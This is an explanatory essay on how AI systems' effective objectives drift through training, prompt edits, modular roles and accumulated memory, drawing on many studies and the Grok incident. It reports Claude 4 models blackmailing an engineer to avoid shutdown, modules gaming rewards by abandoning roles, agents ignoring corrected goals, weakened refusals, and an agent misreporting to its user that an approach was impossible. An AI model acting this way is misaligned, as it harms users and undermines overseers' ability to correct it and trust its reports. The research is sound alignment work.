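If unwanted traits spread so easily, wanted ones might too. The best evidence that they can comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, these models sometimes took harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid being shut down, such as blackmailing an engineer with evidence of an affair.

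The diagnosis illustrates how an addition can expose an old gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which was enough while people mostly chatted with Claude. Once the models worked as agents that could read email and take actions, they faced situations that the training had never covered. Kutasov and colleagues think the models then fell back on what they had absorbed in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The researchers also considered whether later training had encouraged the behaviour, but alignment improved during reinforcement learning, which counts against that explanation.

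They then compared several ways to repair Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Size in tokens (word pieces) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
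| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in almost the same situation barely helped, but examples that also gave the reasons for the action helped a great deal. The advice data, conversations in which the AI faces no dilemma and takes no action, did as well as the largest set of dilemmas with less than 1/28 of the text. The quality of this data depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misaligned share went back up to 19 percent.

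The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training also aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would survive training that rewarded conflicting behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

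Training directly on the test lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in the newer way. A team that adds training data after each incident could end up with a model that passes a test for every past incident but has otherwise improved very little.

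Some methods for repairing specific failures also work outside the conditions they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each agent worked on one failure at a time, and a product in use for years would need many such repairs in the same model, where they might interfere with one another.

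Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came out in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

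The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly, and they succeeded in only a handful of scenarios, with models that are now old. Models have since taken on longer and more varied work, so training has to cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues report measurements, while Lindsey gives an overall judgement, but one that takes in more recent models and real incidents. It seems safest to conclude that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions, and that neither is yet reliable enough for developers to skip testing the result in each new setting.

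The unintended effects of training thus seem to spread to other behaviour, while the intended effects do not. Part of this difference may come from which cases get reported. People have no reason to write about a reward that affects only the behaviour it was meant for, but they do have a reason to write about one that fills a coding agent's answers with references to goblins. Developers also apply different standards to the two, because a bad trait is a problem if it appears in a few unexpected places, whereas a good trait has to appear nearly everywhere.

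### Why the order of training matters

Most experiments so far measure the effects of adding one or two rounds of training. A model in long use may go through a dozen, and later rounds act on whatever the earlier ones left behind. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how they should behave, after pre-training and before alignment fine-tuning. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

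Tracing a behaviour requires knowing a model's earlier training as well as its latest training data. Two airlines could fine-tune on the same conversations, keep perfect records of that step, and still get assistants that handle refunds differently because the underlying models had been trained differently. Often another company holds the information about that earlier training.

A model keeps some evidence of its past training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and used simple tools to identify the subject from the change in activations. However, the method requires the earlier model, and it recovers what the training was about but not why someone wanted it.

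### What gets written down along the way

The largest public record of models built from other models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees using data on all 1.86 million models there. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7 percent of downloads on the site go to models that have gone through at least two rounds of derivation.

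Each model's main documentation is its model card, a page that can describe its training, intended use and risks. About 67 percent of the models have a card, and nearly all models that belong to a family tree do. When a parent and child both have one, the parent's is on average about twice as long, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derived models have cards that contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that software wrote much of the text.

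A shorter card isn't necessarily worse. A developer who makes a small adjustment to a well-documented model may sensibly describe only the adjustment and rely on the parent's card for the rest, as long as that card stays online and still describes the version the developer used. Length is also a crude measure, and Laufer and colleagues did not check how many cards give a reason for the fine-tuning.

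The figures on licences come closer to testing whether upstream conditions survive. The licence changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, usually to more permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions. The next developer could read the model card carefully and not learn that the original makers had ruled out a use.

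These records cover only the labels and documents that developers chose to declare, so they can't show whether the models' behaviour also drifted. They do show how little information a later developer may have about a model. OpenAI found the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data because it still had the data and could search it. Someone who downloads a fourth-generation model from Hugging Face may have only its weights and an automatically generated page.

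## What happens to each part's role when tools, prompts and modules are added?

A model card describes a single model, but companies usually deploy a model inside a compound system, made of several models, tools or modules with assigned roles. How the designers divide the work reflects part of their intention. Suppose the airline splits its assistant into a retriever, which searches the current refund rules, and a reader, which answers the customer from the passages the retriever finds. One large model could answer many of these questions from what it learned in training, but the rules change, and the airline wants the written version to override what the model learned. Its engineers may never write that preference down because the retriever seems to enforce it, but the preference has an effect only as long as the reader uses the passages.

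In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker tested whether modules keep to their assigned roles when training rewards only the system's final answer. In both systems they built, accuracy rose while one module increasingly abandoned its role, which they call role drift.

### What a role prompt changes

The modules in these experiments get their roles from prompts. The reader's role prompt tells it to answer from the retrieved passages, or to say so if they don't support an answer. A neutral prompt asks only for a concise answer. Running the same model with each prompt shows what difference the role makes to every token the model might write next. The role utility of a token v is

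u(v) = log [ p(v | role prompt) / p(v | neutral prompt) ]

where p is the probability of v given the prompt and the text so far. If the reader gives the word "no" a probability of 60 percent with the role prompt and 30 percent with the neutral one, the role utility of "no" is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the second figure to 60 percent as well, the utility falls to zero, and the role prompt no longer affects that word.

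The quantity u is called a "utility" because the model's behaviour with the role prompt is mathematically equivalent to maximising u while staying close to its behaviour with the neutral prompt. This holds for any pair of prompts, so it is not evidence that a module has goals.

To keep a role in place, the researchers save a copy of the model before reinforcement learning and subtract a penalty, the Role Anchor, from the reward:

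training objective = reward − λ · average of [ ū_now(v) − ū_before(v) ]²

The average covers the five most likely tokens at each position in the text, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. The bar means that the mean over those five tokens has been subtracted from the utility, since adding the same amount to every token's utility would not change the model's choices. The model can therefore get better at its task, as long as the role prompt keeps shifting its word choices in the same directions and by about as much as before.

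A low utility is ambiguous, though, because a reader that learned to rely on the passages under either prompt would also have a utility near zero. The anchor would penalise that reader even though it was working as intended. The experiments therefore also needed direct tests of behaviour.

### Better answers from modules that left their roles

The first system answers yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia. One small model writes a search query, a fixed search tool fetches a passage, and a second small model (the reader) reads the passage and answers. To test whether the reader used the passage, the researchers replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. If the new passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California, a reader that uses the passage should change its answer from yes to no.

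Before reinforcement learning, the reader followed the swapped passage in 86 percent of tests. Afterwards it did so in 54 percent, close to the 50.6 percent expected from a reader that ignored the passages. The search tool sometimes fetched the wrong passage, so answering from memory was often safer, and the reward did not depend on whether the reader used its memory or the passage.

The second system splits a hard question into parts. A decomposer reads the question and some supporting passages and writes simpler sub-questions, which a much smaller model, the solver, answers in order. The decomposer isn't supposed to put answers into the sub-questions. For a question about the county that contains Imperial, Texas, it should first ask which county that is, then refer to the answer only as "#1". Instead, it wrote "Pecos County" into the later sub-questions, which left the solver with less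 to work out. The share of sub-questions in which the decomposer included answers rose from 14 to 60 percent, with most of the increase in a single round of training, when the rate tripled.

With the anchor, both modules largely kept to their roles, but the systems got fewer questions right:

| Result late in training | No anchor | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader system: correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
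| Reader: follows a swapped passage | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader: correct despite an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer system: correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions with planted answers | 59.6% | 14.3% |

The unanchored reader followed a swapped passage 54 percent of the time according to the paper's text, and 58.9 percent according to its summary of results. Both figures are far below the anchored reader's score.

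The decomposer system gained 31 percentage points over its untrained version without the anchor, but only 5.7 with the anchor, which made the decomposer keep to its role. Averaged over three training runs, the anchor removed 86 percent of the gain, though this figure varied considerably between runs (±19 points).

Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning came from the decomposer doing the solver's work. This conclusion assumes that the anchor blocked only the shortcut. Their analysis of the training partly supports that assumption, since the anchored updates hardly moved the model in the direction associated with planting answers. But successive updates also stopped pointing in any consistent direction, which could mean that there was little legitimate learning to be had, as the researchers think, or that the anchor hindered it.

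The solver was deliberately very weak, partly to increase the pressure on the decomposer, so 86 percent is unlikely to be typical. The experiments covered only two question-answering tasks and used models of seven billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than current commercial ones. The anchor also relies on the original prompt having expressed the right role and had the intended effect. In a check on the base model, the reader's role prompt raised the rate of following swapped passages only from 58 to 66 percent. If the airline later wants the reader to do something different, the anchor will hold it to the old role until someone replaces the reference copy. Companies that rent a model through a provider's interface usually can't use the method, because it requires access to the weights.

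These experiments are relevant to systems that accumulate components, even though no modules were added during them, because each added module has a role that the final score may not check, and later changes rely on the earlier roles. When the airline shortens its refund deadline, its engineers will update the documents and expect the answers to change. A drifted reader would keep quoting the old deadline, and the engineers might well look for the fault in the documents they had just edited.

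### Prompts that gain conditions

Developers also keep editing the prompts that assign the roles. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Of these, 30.1 percent were additions and 8.8 percent were removals. Most of the rest altered or rephrased existing text. Of the 942 edits that added, altered or removed a particular part of a prompt, 60 percent concerned conditions on how to do the task. Only two edits changed the directive, which states the task.

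A prompt can therefore drift while its stated purpose stays the same. The airline's prompt could begin with "Settle the customer's complaint" for years, while a growing list of conditions about brevity, vouchers and when to involve staff determined which settlements customers got.

Few of the changes in the study came with a reason. Of 931 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to saved changes, only 204 (21.9 percent) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those described the change in terms as general as "Update prompts". Only the other 62, under 7 percent of the total, gave any detail about what changed or why. A language model picked out the relevant messages and may have missed some, and developers may have explained their reasons elsewhere, such as in code reviews.

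The researchers also confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt inconsistent. One prompt required chapters of a meaningful length and later told the model to keep it short. These were only about 1% of the edits, but contradictions are the easiest conflicts to find. "Keep replies short" and "explain the customer's options" are compatible, but following both requires a trade-off that nobody has specified. Developers would need tests to see how a model makes that trade-off. When Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to compare models' responses before and after documented prompt changes, they found usable test cases or example inputs in only 7 of 101 projects.

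### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents have made this kind of growth easier to study. Many software projects now keep standing instructions for the agent, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone, in a file usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The project's public history preserves every version of the file, so researchers can trace an instruction from when it was added to when it was deleted.

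*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3 percent of 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub in October 2026, and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions ran to 818 words, and 81.8 percent of projects had edited theirs since creating them. In 1.6 percent of projects, a software tool had inserted its own text. For example, the development server for the web framework Next.js adds a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. The people responsible for a file may therefore not have written, or even read, everything in it.

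Most edits make the files longer. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 files and read 100 randomly sampled later changes by hand. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and only 19 deleted any.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life, and the median file ended with 39. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in wholesale rewrites, which removed at least three quarters of a file. The files then started growing again. Of the instructions that people later added back, 60 percent had been removed in a rewrite.

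Chakrabarti's explanation is that people can't safely delete an instruction once they have lost the reason for it. Adding one is easy, but deleting one is harder because two instructions may cover the same need, so that each looks useless while the other is present. The same problem arises with entangled ranking signals. To be sure which of 39 instructions are dispensable, someone would in principle have to test every combination, about 550 billion versions of the file. Recording the reason for each instruction would make most of that testing unnecessary.

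The deletion records fit this account. Leaving out wholesale rewrites, the chance that the next change to a file deleted a given instruction fell with the instruction's age, roughly as

chance of deletion = 0.072 · e^(−0.222 · age)

where age is the number of changes to the file since the instruction appeared. The chance is about 6 percent at an age of one change and under 1 percent at ten. It falls so quickly that, on this curve, about three quarters of instructions would stay forever unless someone rewrote the whole file.

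Chakrabarti also tested a version of a simpler explanation, that bad instructions are deleted early and good ones remain, and it fitted the data worse. An instruction's author was 1.33 times as likely as other people to delete it, perhaps because authors remember why they wrote an instruction or feel freer to delete their own text. The study covers only public GitHub projects, and the system prompts of commercial assistants may change differently.

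Both studies found that most instructions lack a recorded reason, but they disagree widely on how many have one. Zarzycki found no reason in 74 percent of directives, leaving about a quarter with one, while Chakrabarti found a reason in only 0.9 percent of instructions. Much of the gap probably comes from their methods. Chakrabarti searched each instruction for phrases such as "because" and "so that", which would miss a reason in the sentence before. Zarzycki had a language model judge each statement in context, and warns that the models often assigned statements different topics than a human reviewer did.

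Developers rarely prune the rules they write for AI code editors. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out the reasons for 511 rule changes and found that only nine removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant. When developers were correcting an AI's mistake, they added a new rule in 22 of 32 cases. Cai and colleagues also measured projects' compliance with 160 rules, which averaged 49 percent over the five commits before a rule change, reached 76 percent at the change, and fell to about 65 percent four or five commits later. A developer who notices the decline might add yet another rule.

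Deletions in that study were spread unevenly. Developers seldom changed security rules, but 62 percent of the changes they made were deletions, though the sample is small (about 13 of 21 changes). Cai and colleagues think developers turned to dedicated security tools instead. Where they didn't, the files would have kept their formatting rules but lost some safeguards, which would change the agent's priorities.

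Some files hardly change. Cai and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which most files in an older format, .cursorrules, stayed unchanged after they were first written. Growth is also weak evidence of objective drift, because thirty extra instructions about test commands and file names could leave an agent's aims unchanged. The effect of growth on token use is easier to measure. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites work by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran the same model with 35 successive releases of the software around it. Tokens per task rose by more than 70 percent, but the share of tasks solved did not rise significantly.

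### Grok's retired instructions

In July 2025, instructions that were no longer meant to be in use changed the behaviour of Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, first discussed removing the posts, blocking hate speech and updating the model. In a fuller statement a few days later, xAI said the cause was outside the model.

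According to that statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes at length, an update to "an upstream code path" took effect at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 and unexpectedly brought deprecated instructions into Grok's handling of users' posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that, with these instructions in its prompt, Grok echoed whatever people on X, including extremists, were posting. The update was live for 16 hours. Afterwards, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. In the statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also quotes, the company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

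If xAI is right, the model's weights were the same before and after the update, so to trace the behaviour an investigator needed to know exactly which text reached the model on July 8 and which change had put it there. An operator that keeps past versions of its models but not of the code that assembles their prompts could not have found this out.

However, calling the cause independent of the model goes too far. Running the same posts through Grok with and without the old instructions could show that the instructions made the difference, but not that the model was irrelevant, because another model with the same instructions might have refused to echo extremists. The behaviour came from both the instructions and the model's tendency to follow them, and xAI could stop it by changing either. xAI was also investigating itself, and it had an incentive to blame an update because a bad model would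 be more embarrassing.

The word "deprecated" implies that someone had already decided against these instructions. In Wnuk and colleagues' survey, most answers favoured labelling obsolete requirements and keeping them over deleting them. Keeping them is fairly safe in a document that only people read, but an instruction left in running code can reach a model again, and the model may not be able to tell that it was retired.

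Grok's behaviour changed overnight, whereas objective drift builds up gradually. The change was also impossible to miss. By contrast, if a routine update to the airline's assistant revived an old instruction to favour vouchers, the replies would still be polite and customers might well be satisfied, so nobody would have an obvious reason to look at the upstream code.

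## Does accumulated memory change what an agent pursues?

Unlike a prompt file, which someone has to edit, an agent's memory changes as a by-product of its work. Goal drift normally ends with the session in which it occurs, but if the agent saves something from that session and reads it in later ones, the drift can persist and become part of objective drift.

### What an agent remembers

Agents keep several kinds of memory, and each reaches later decisions by a different route:

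- The running context is everything in the current session, including the prompt, the conversation, the results of tool calls and the agent's own earlier replies. The model takes all of it into account at each new step, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later decision.
- Summaries replace older parts of the context when it grows too long, a step that developers call compaction. From then on, the agent works from the summary's wording and may have no access to the original.
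- Stored facts and preferences sit in a database outside the session. A search typically selects the entries that resemble the current request and adds them to the prompt, so a remark from last spring can turn up in today's conversation.
- Learned skills are procedures or small programs that the agent has saved from earlier tasks. They return as advice on how to do the next task, or as tools the agent can call.

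*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer agents decide when to add, update or delete memory entries. An error in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting can persist, and later entries can build on it, whereas a bad search result from a fixed collection of documents affects only one answer.

### Holding a goal through one long session

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation to measure goal drift. An agent manages the portfolio of an invented firm, and its system prompt assigns it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step stands for a quarter, in which the agent reads prices and news and buys or sells stocks. News articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders push it toward a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly tell it to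 change its goal. Because each stock suits only one of the two goals, the researchers could measure drift from the agent's purchases:

drift = s₀ − s₁

Here s₀ is the share of available money that the agent, under no pressure, put into stocks suited to its assigned goal, and s₁ is the share it put into them under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a drift of 0.2, and a rise counts as zero drift. In some experiments, the agent first had to pursue the other goal temporarily. For these, the researchers also measured drift through inaction, which is how much of the other goal's stock the agent failed to sell afterwards.

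The wording of the prompt made a large difference. All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. When the goal was profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two most capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both exceeded 0.9. When the goal was low emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Describing the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and instructing it to ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

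The best-known result comes from a harder test that used the emphatic prompt. The agents had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a means to an end, then recognise without being told when to return to reducing emissions. Over more than 100,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude's near-perfect result depends on a prompt that ruled out any trade-off. An airline can't easily write such a prompt, because it wants its assistant to weigh fairness, cost and speed against one another.

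To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues also replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They suggest that agents copy the patterns of behaviour in their context, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, drift depends less on the length of an agent's memory than on the behaviour recorded in it.

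### Newer models and inherited histories

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the simulation with models from 2025 and an even more explicit prompt. Over 30 steps under pressure, every newer model kept to its goal apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

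In a longer version of the experiment, where the inherited history included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old memory puts the new model in a similar position, though short notes contain much less behaviour to copy than a full transcript.

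Another test is more worrying for operators who rely on correcting the prompt. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. If the airline corrected its prompt during a long session, it would need to check that the assistant's behaviour had changed too.

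How closely a model followed its system prompt was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B often followed the system prompt when a user's message contradicted it, yet it was among the models most affected by inherited histories. Drift also depended on the setting. Most models recovered from an inherited history in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The researchers think sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Both simulations had a fairly clear right choice at every step, which the airline's assistant often won't have.

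### Drift toward a model's own values

Whether an agent drifts also depends on the values it learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on twelve tasks in a row. An instruction file favoured one value over another, for example by telling the agents to write passwords into the code for convenience. Comments in the code argued for the opposite value.

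GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5 were more likely to break an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. In the clearest case, GPT-5-mini was told to save time by skipping a repeated login check. It complied at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. The other two models mostly complied in that test. In another test, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction, giving up privacy when comments argued that the data would be more useful without it.

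It's debatable how much of this was a loss of the goal. Some comments looked like notices from auditors or company lawyers banning exactly what the instruction required. A human programmer who found such a notice would be right to stop and ask, and the agents may have treated it as a newer, more authoritative order. The pressure also continued with each task, so the rise in violations may reflect repeated arguments more than the length of the session. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to separate the causes. Even so, an instruction that conflicts with a model's training may need more frequent checks than one that agrees with it.

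### Preferences that reach the wrong decision

The experiments so far took place within single sessions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied stored user preferences, which can carry over from one task to an unrelated one. In one example, an agent has stored that a user likes to skim novels. When it later has to merge a large product catalogue for the user's work, it sets the validation to "quick", although the task calls for "comprehensive".

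They compared three conditions. The agent had no memories of the user's habits, neutral memories, or memories that revealed a bias such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories were similar in length and detail to the biased ones, so they showed how much the mere presence of memories changed the agent's choices. For each condition, the researchers counted how many safety-critical or otherwise important settings had moved to a worse value than without memories:

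degradation rate = settings that got worse / all critical settings

tool-drift = rate with biased memories − rate with neutral memories

Across 105 scenarios, all eight models drifted:

| Model | Neutral memories | Biased memories | Tool-drift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 83.0% | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 79.7% | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9% | 72.3% | 64.4 |
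| Kimi K2.5 | 12.0% | 70.0% | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1% | 66.0% | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 50.0% | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 40.7% | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2% | 38.3% | 33.1 |

These settings express trade-offs, such as speed against thoroughness, so the experiment comes close to measuring how memory changes an effective objective. However, it tests a worst case, because an AI system rewrote the scenarios over as many as four attempts to produce the most drift in GPT-5.2. It doesn't measure how often real users' memories cause trouble. Some of the drift also came from vocabulary that the memories shared with the task. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, drift fell from 74.2 to 63.2 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43.0 to 17.7 in GPT-5.4.

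A few biased memories could be enough to degrade an agent's behavior. In the 21 scenarios about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro's degradation rate was 7 percent with only neutral memories, 88 percent when a quarter of the memories were biased, and 89 percent when all of them were. GPT-5.4's rate rose more gradually, reaching 31 percent when all the memories were biased. The main results give 48 percent for GPT-5.4 in the same scenarios, so the exact figure is uncertain.

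Biased memories shifted Llama 3.3 70B's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be, for instance, hasty or frugal. In effect, a fact about the user's private life worked like an instruction for the task. Prompting GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 50 to 33 percent, still far above the 7 percent with neutral memories.

Dabas and colleagues also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10 percent as having settings of this kind. They were able to induce drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they sampled, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

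### Lessons an agent draws from success

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from the record of its own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied self-evolving agents, which change their own memory, tools, procedures or weights as they work. One agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies drawn from its attempts. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code without these strategies in its context, and 54.4 percent with them.

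That is a large fall, but the comparison lacks the neutral condition that Dabas and colleagues used, so we can't tell whether the strategies themselves weakened the agent's caution or any long addition to the prompt would have done so. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

Another experiment, closer to the airline's situation, used 40 cases in which an agent's memory listed its past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models chose actions that had scored well before but now harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models chose such actions.

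Shao and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a single agent, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This is the reverse of the airline's voucher problem, but the mechanism could be the same. The rating acted much like a reward signal, although nobody was training the model.

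The episode also suggests that drift is easier to trace in memory than in weights. The researchers found the incident in the agent's logs because the agent had picked up the habit in a particular conversation. When the same team studied models that trained themselves, safety declined gradually over many updates, with no comparable incident. An operator who keeps dated memory entries and the conversations behind them may therefore be able to trace this kind of drift. But the simulation used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and only ten test queries.

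An agent can keep using a saved skill after conditions change and the skill no longer suits them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in customer data. It later used the same tool on medical records. The tool worked as written, but it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. In 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose security weaknesses, eight models created or reused tools unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average.

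### What repeated summarising loses

Repeated summarising could turn a passing remark into a policy. Suppose a customer of the airline writes that a voucher is fine this time because she is flying again in May. The first summary might record that she accepts vouchers, the second that she prefers them, and a third, combining many customers, that the assistant should offer vouchers first. Each summary is shorter and sounds reasonable, but leaves out the upcoming flight that made a voucher acceptable to her. Lam and colleagues warn about this kind of distortion, which they call semantic drift. They argue from how these memory systems work and don't measure how often it happens.

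Dabas and colleagues observed something similar in a single round of storage. The three widely used memory systems they tested often saved a preference as a general rule and left out its personal setting. However, the simulated users had instructions to present their habits as general traits. One went from saying they ate quickly to saying they approached most things that way, so some of the generalising happened before the memory system was involved.

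Most of the measured evidence is about information lost from memory. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project decisions in a simulated 88-turn conversation. They had a model summarise the conversation, added more work, and then had the model summarise the summary. The share of decisions that survived intact was 91 percent after one round, 62 percent after two, and 46 percent after three.

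All 20 decisions differed from common practice. One, for example, set a limit of seven retries where three is usual. A model that had lost one of these decisions fell back on the usual choice, with no sign of uncertainty. Summarising could therefore push a system toward typical behaviour. If the airline's refund policy is more generous than its competitors', the generous terms are probably most at risk, because a model that has lost them will fall back on the industry norm.

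The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Zahn and Chana are promoting a rival memory design and their results on ordinary facts vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled 40 percent of the facts after a 37-fold compression in one experiment, but none after a fivefold compression in another. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) also found that an agent lost about half of twelve facts when each summary overwrote its memory, but the loss was about the same regardless of how often the agent summarised. When the agent could look up the original text, it recalled about 95 percent.

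These tests measure what an agent can recall, while *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines what it does next. In a coding session between two AI agents, one had settled on a way to do exactly what its user wanted. After its context was compacted, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from just before that point. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With the researchers' own compaction method, which preserves the user's messages and the agent's visible replies word for word, the agent kept to its plan about twice as often as with an ordinary summary.

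The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarising program never received. This is a small, fast version of intent debt, since the reason for the work existed only where the next reader couldn't see it. The study covers one case, and the researchers were testing their own product. They also cite research finding that prohibitions fade from compacted memory faster than requirements, and that summaries sometimes contain approvals nobody gave, which have led agents to take unauthorised actions.

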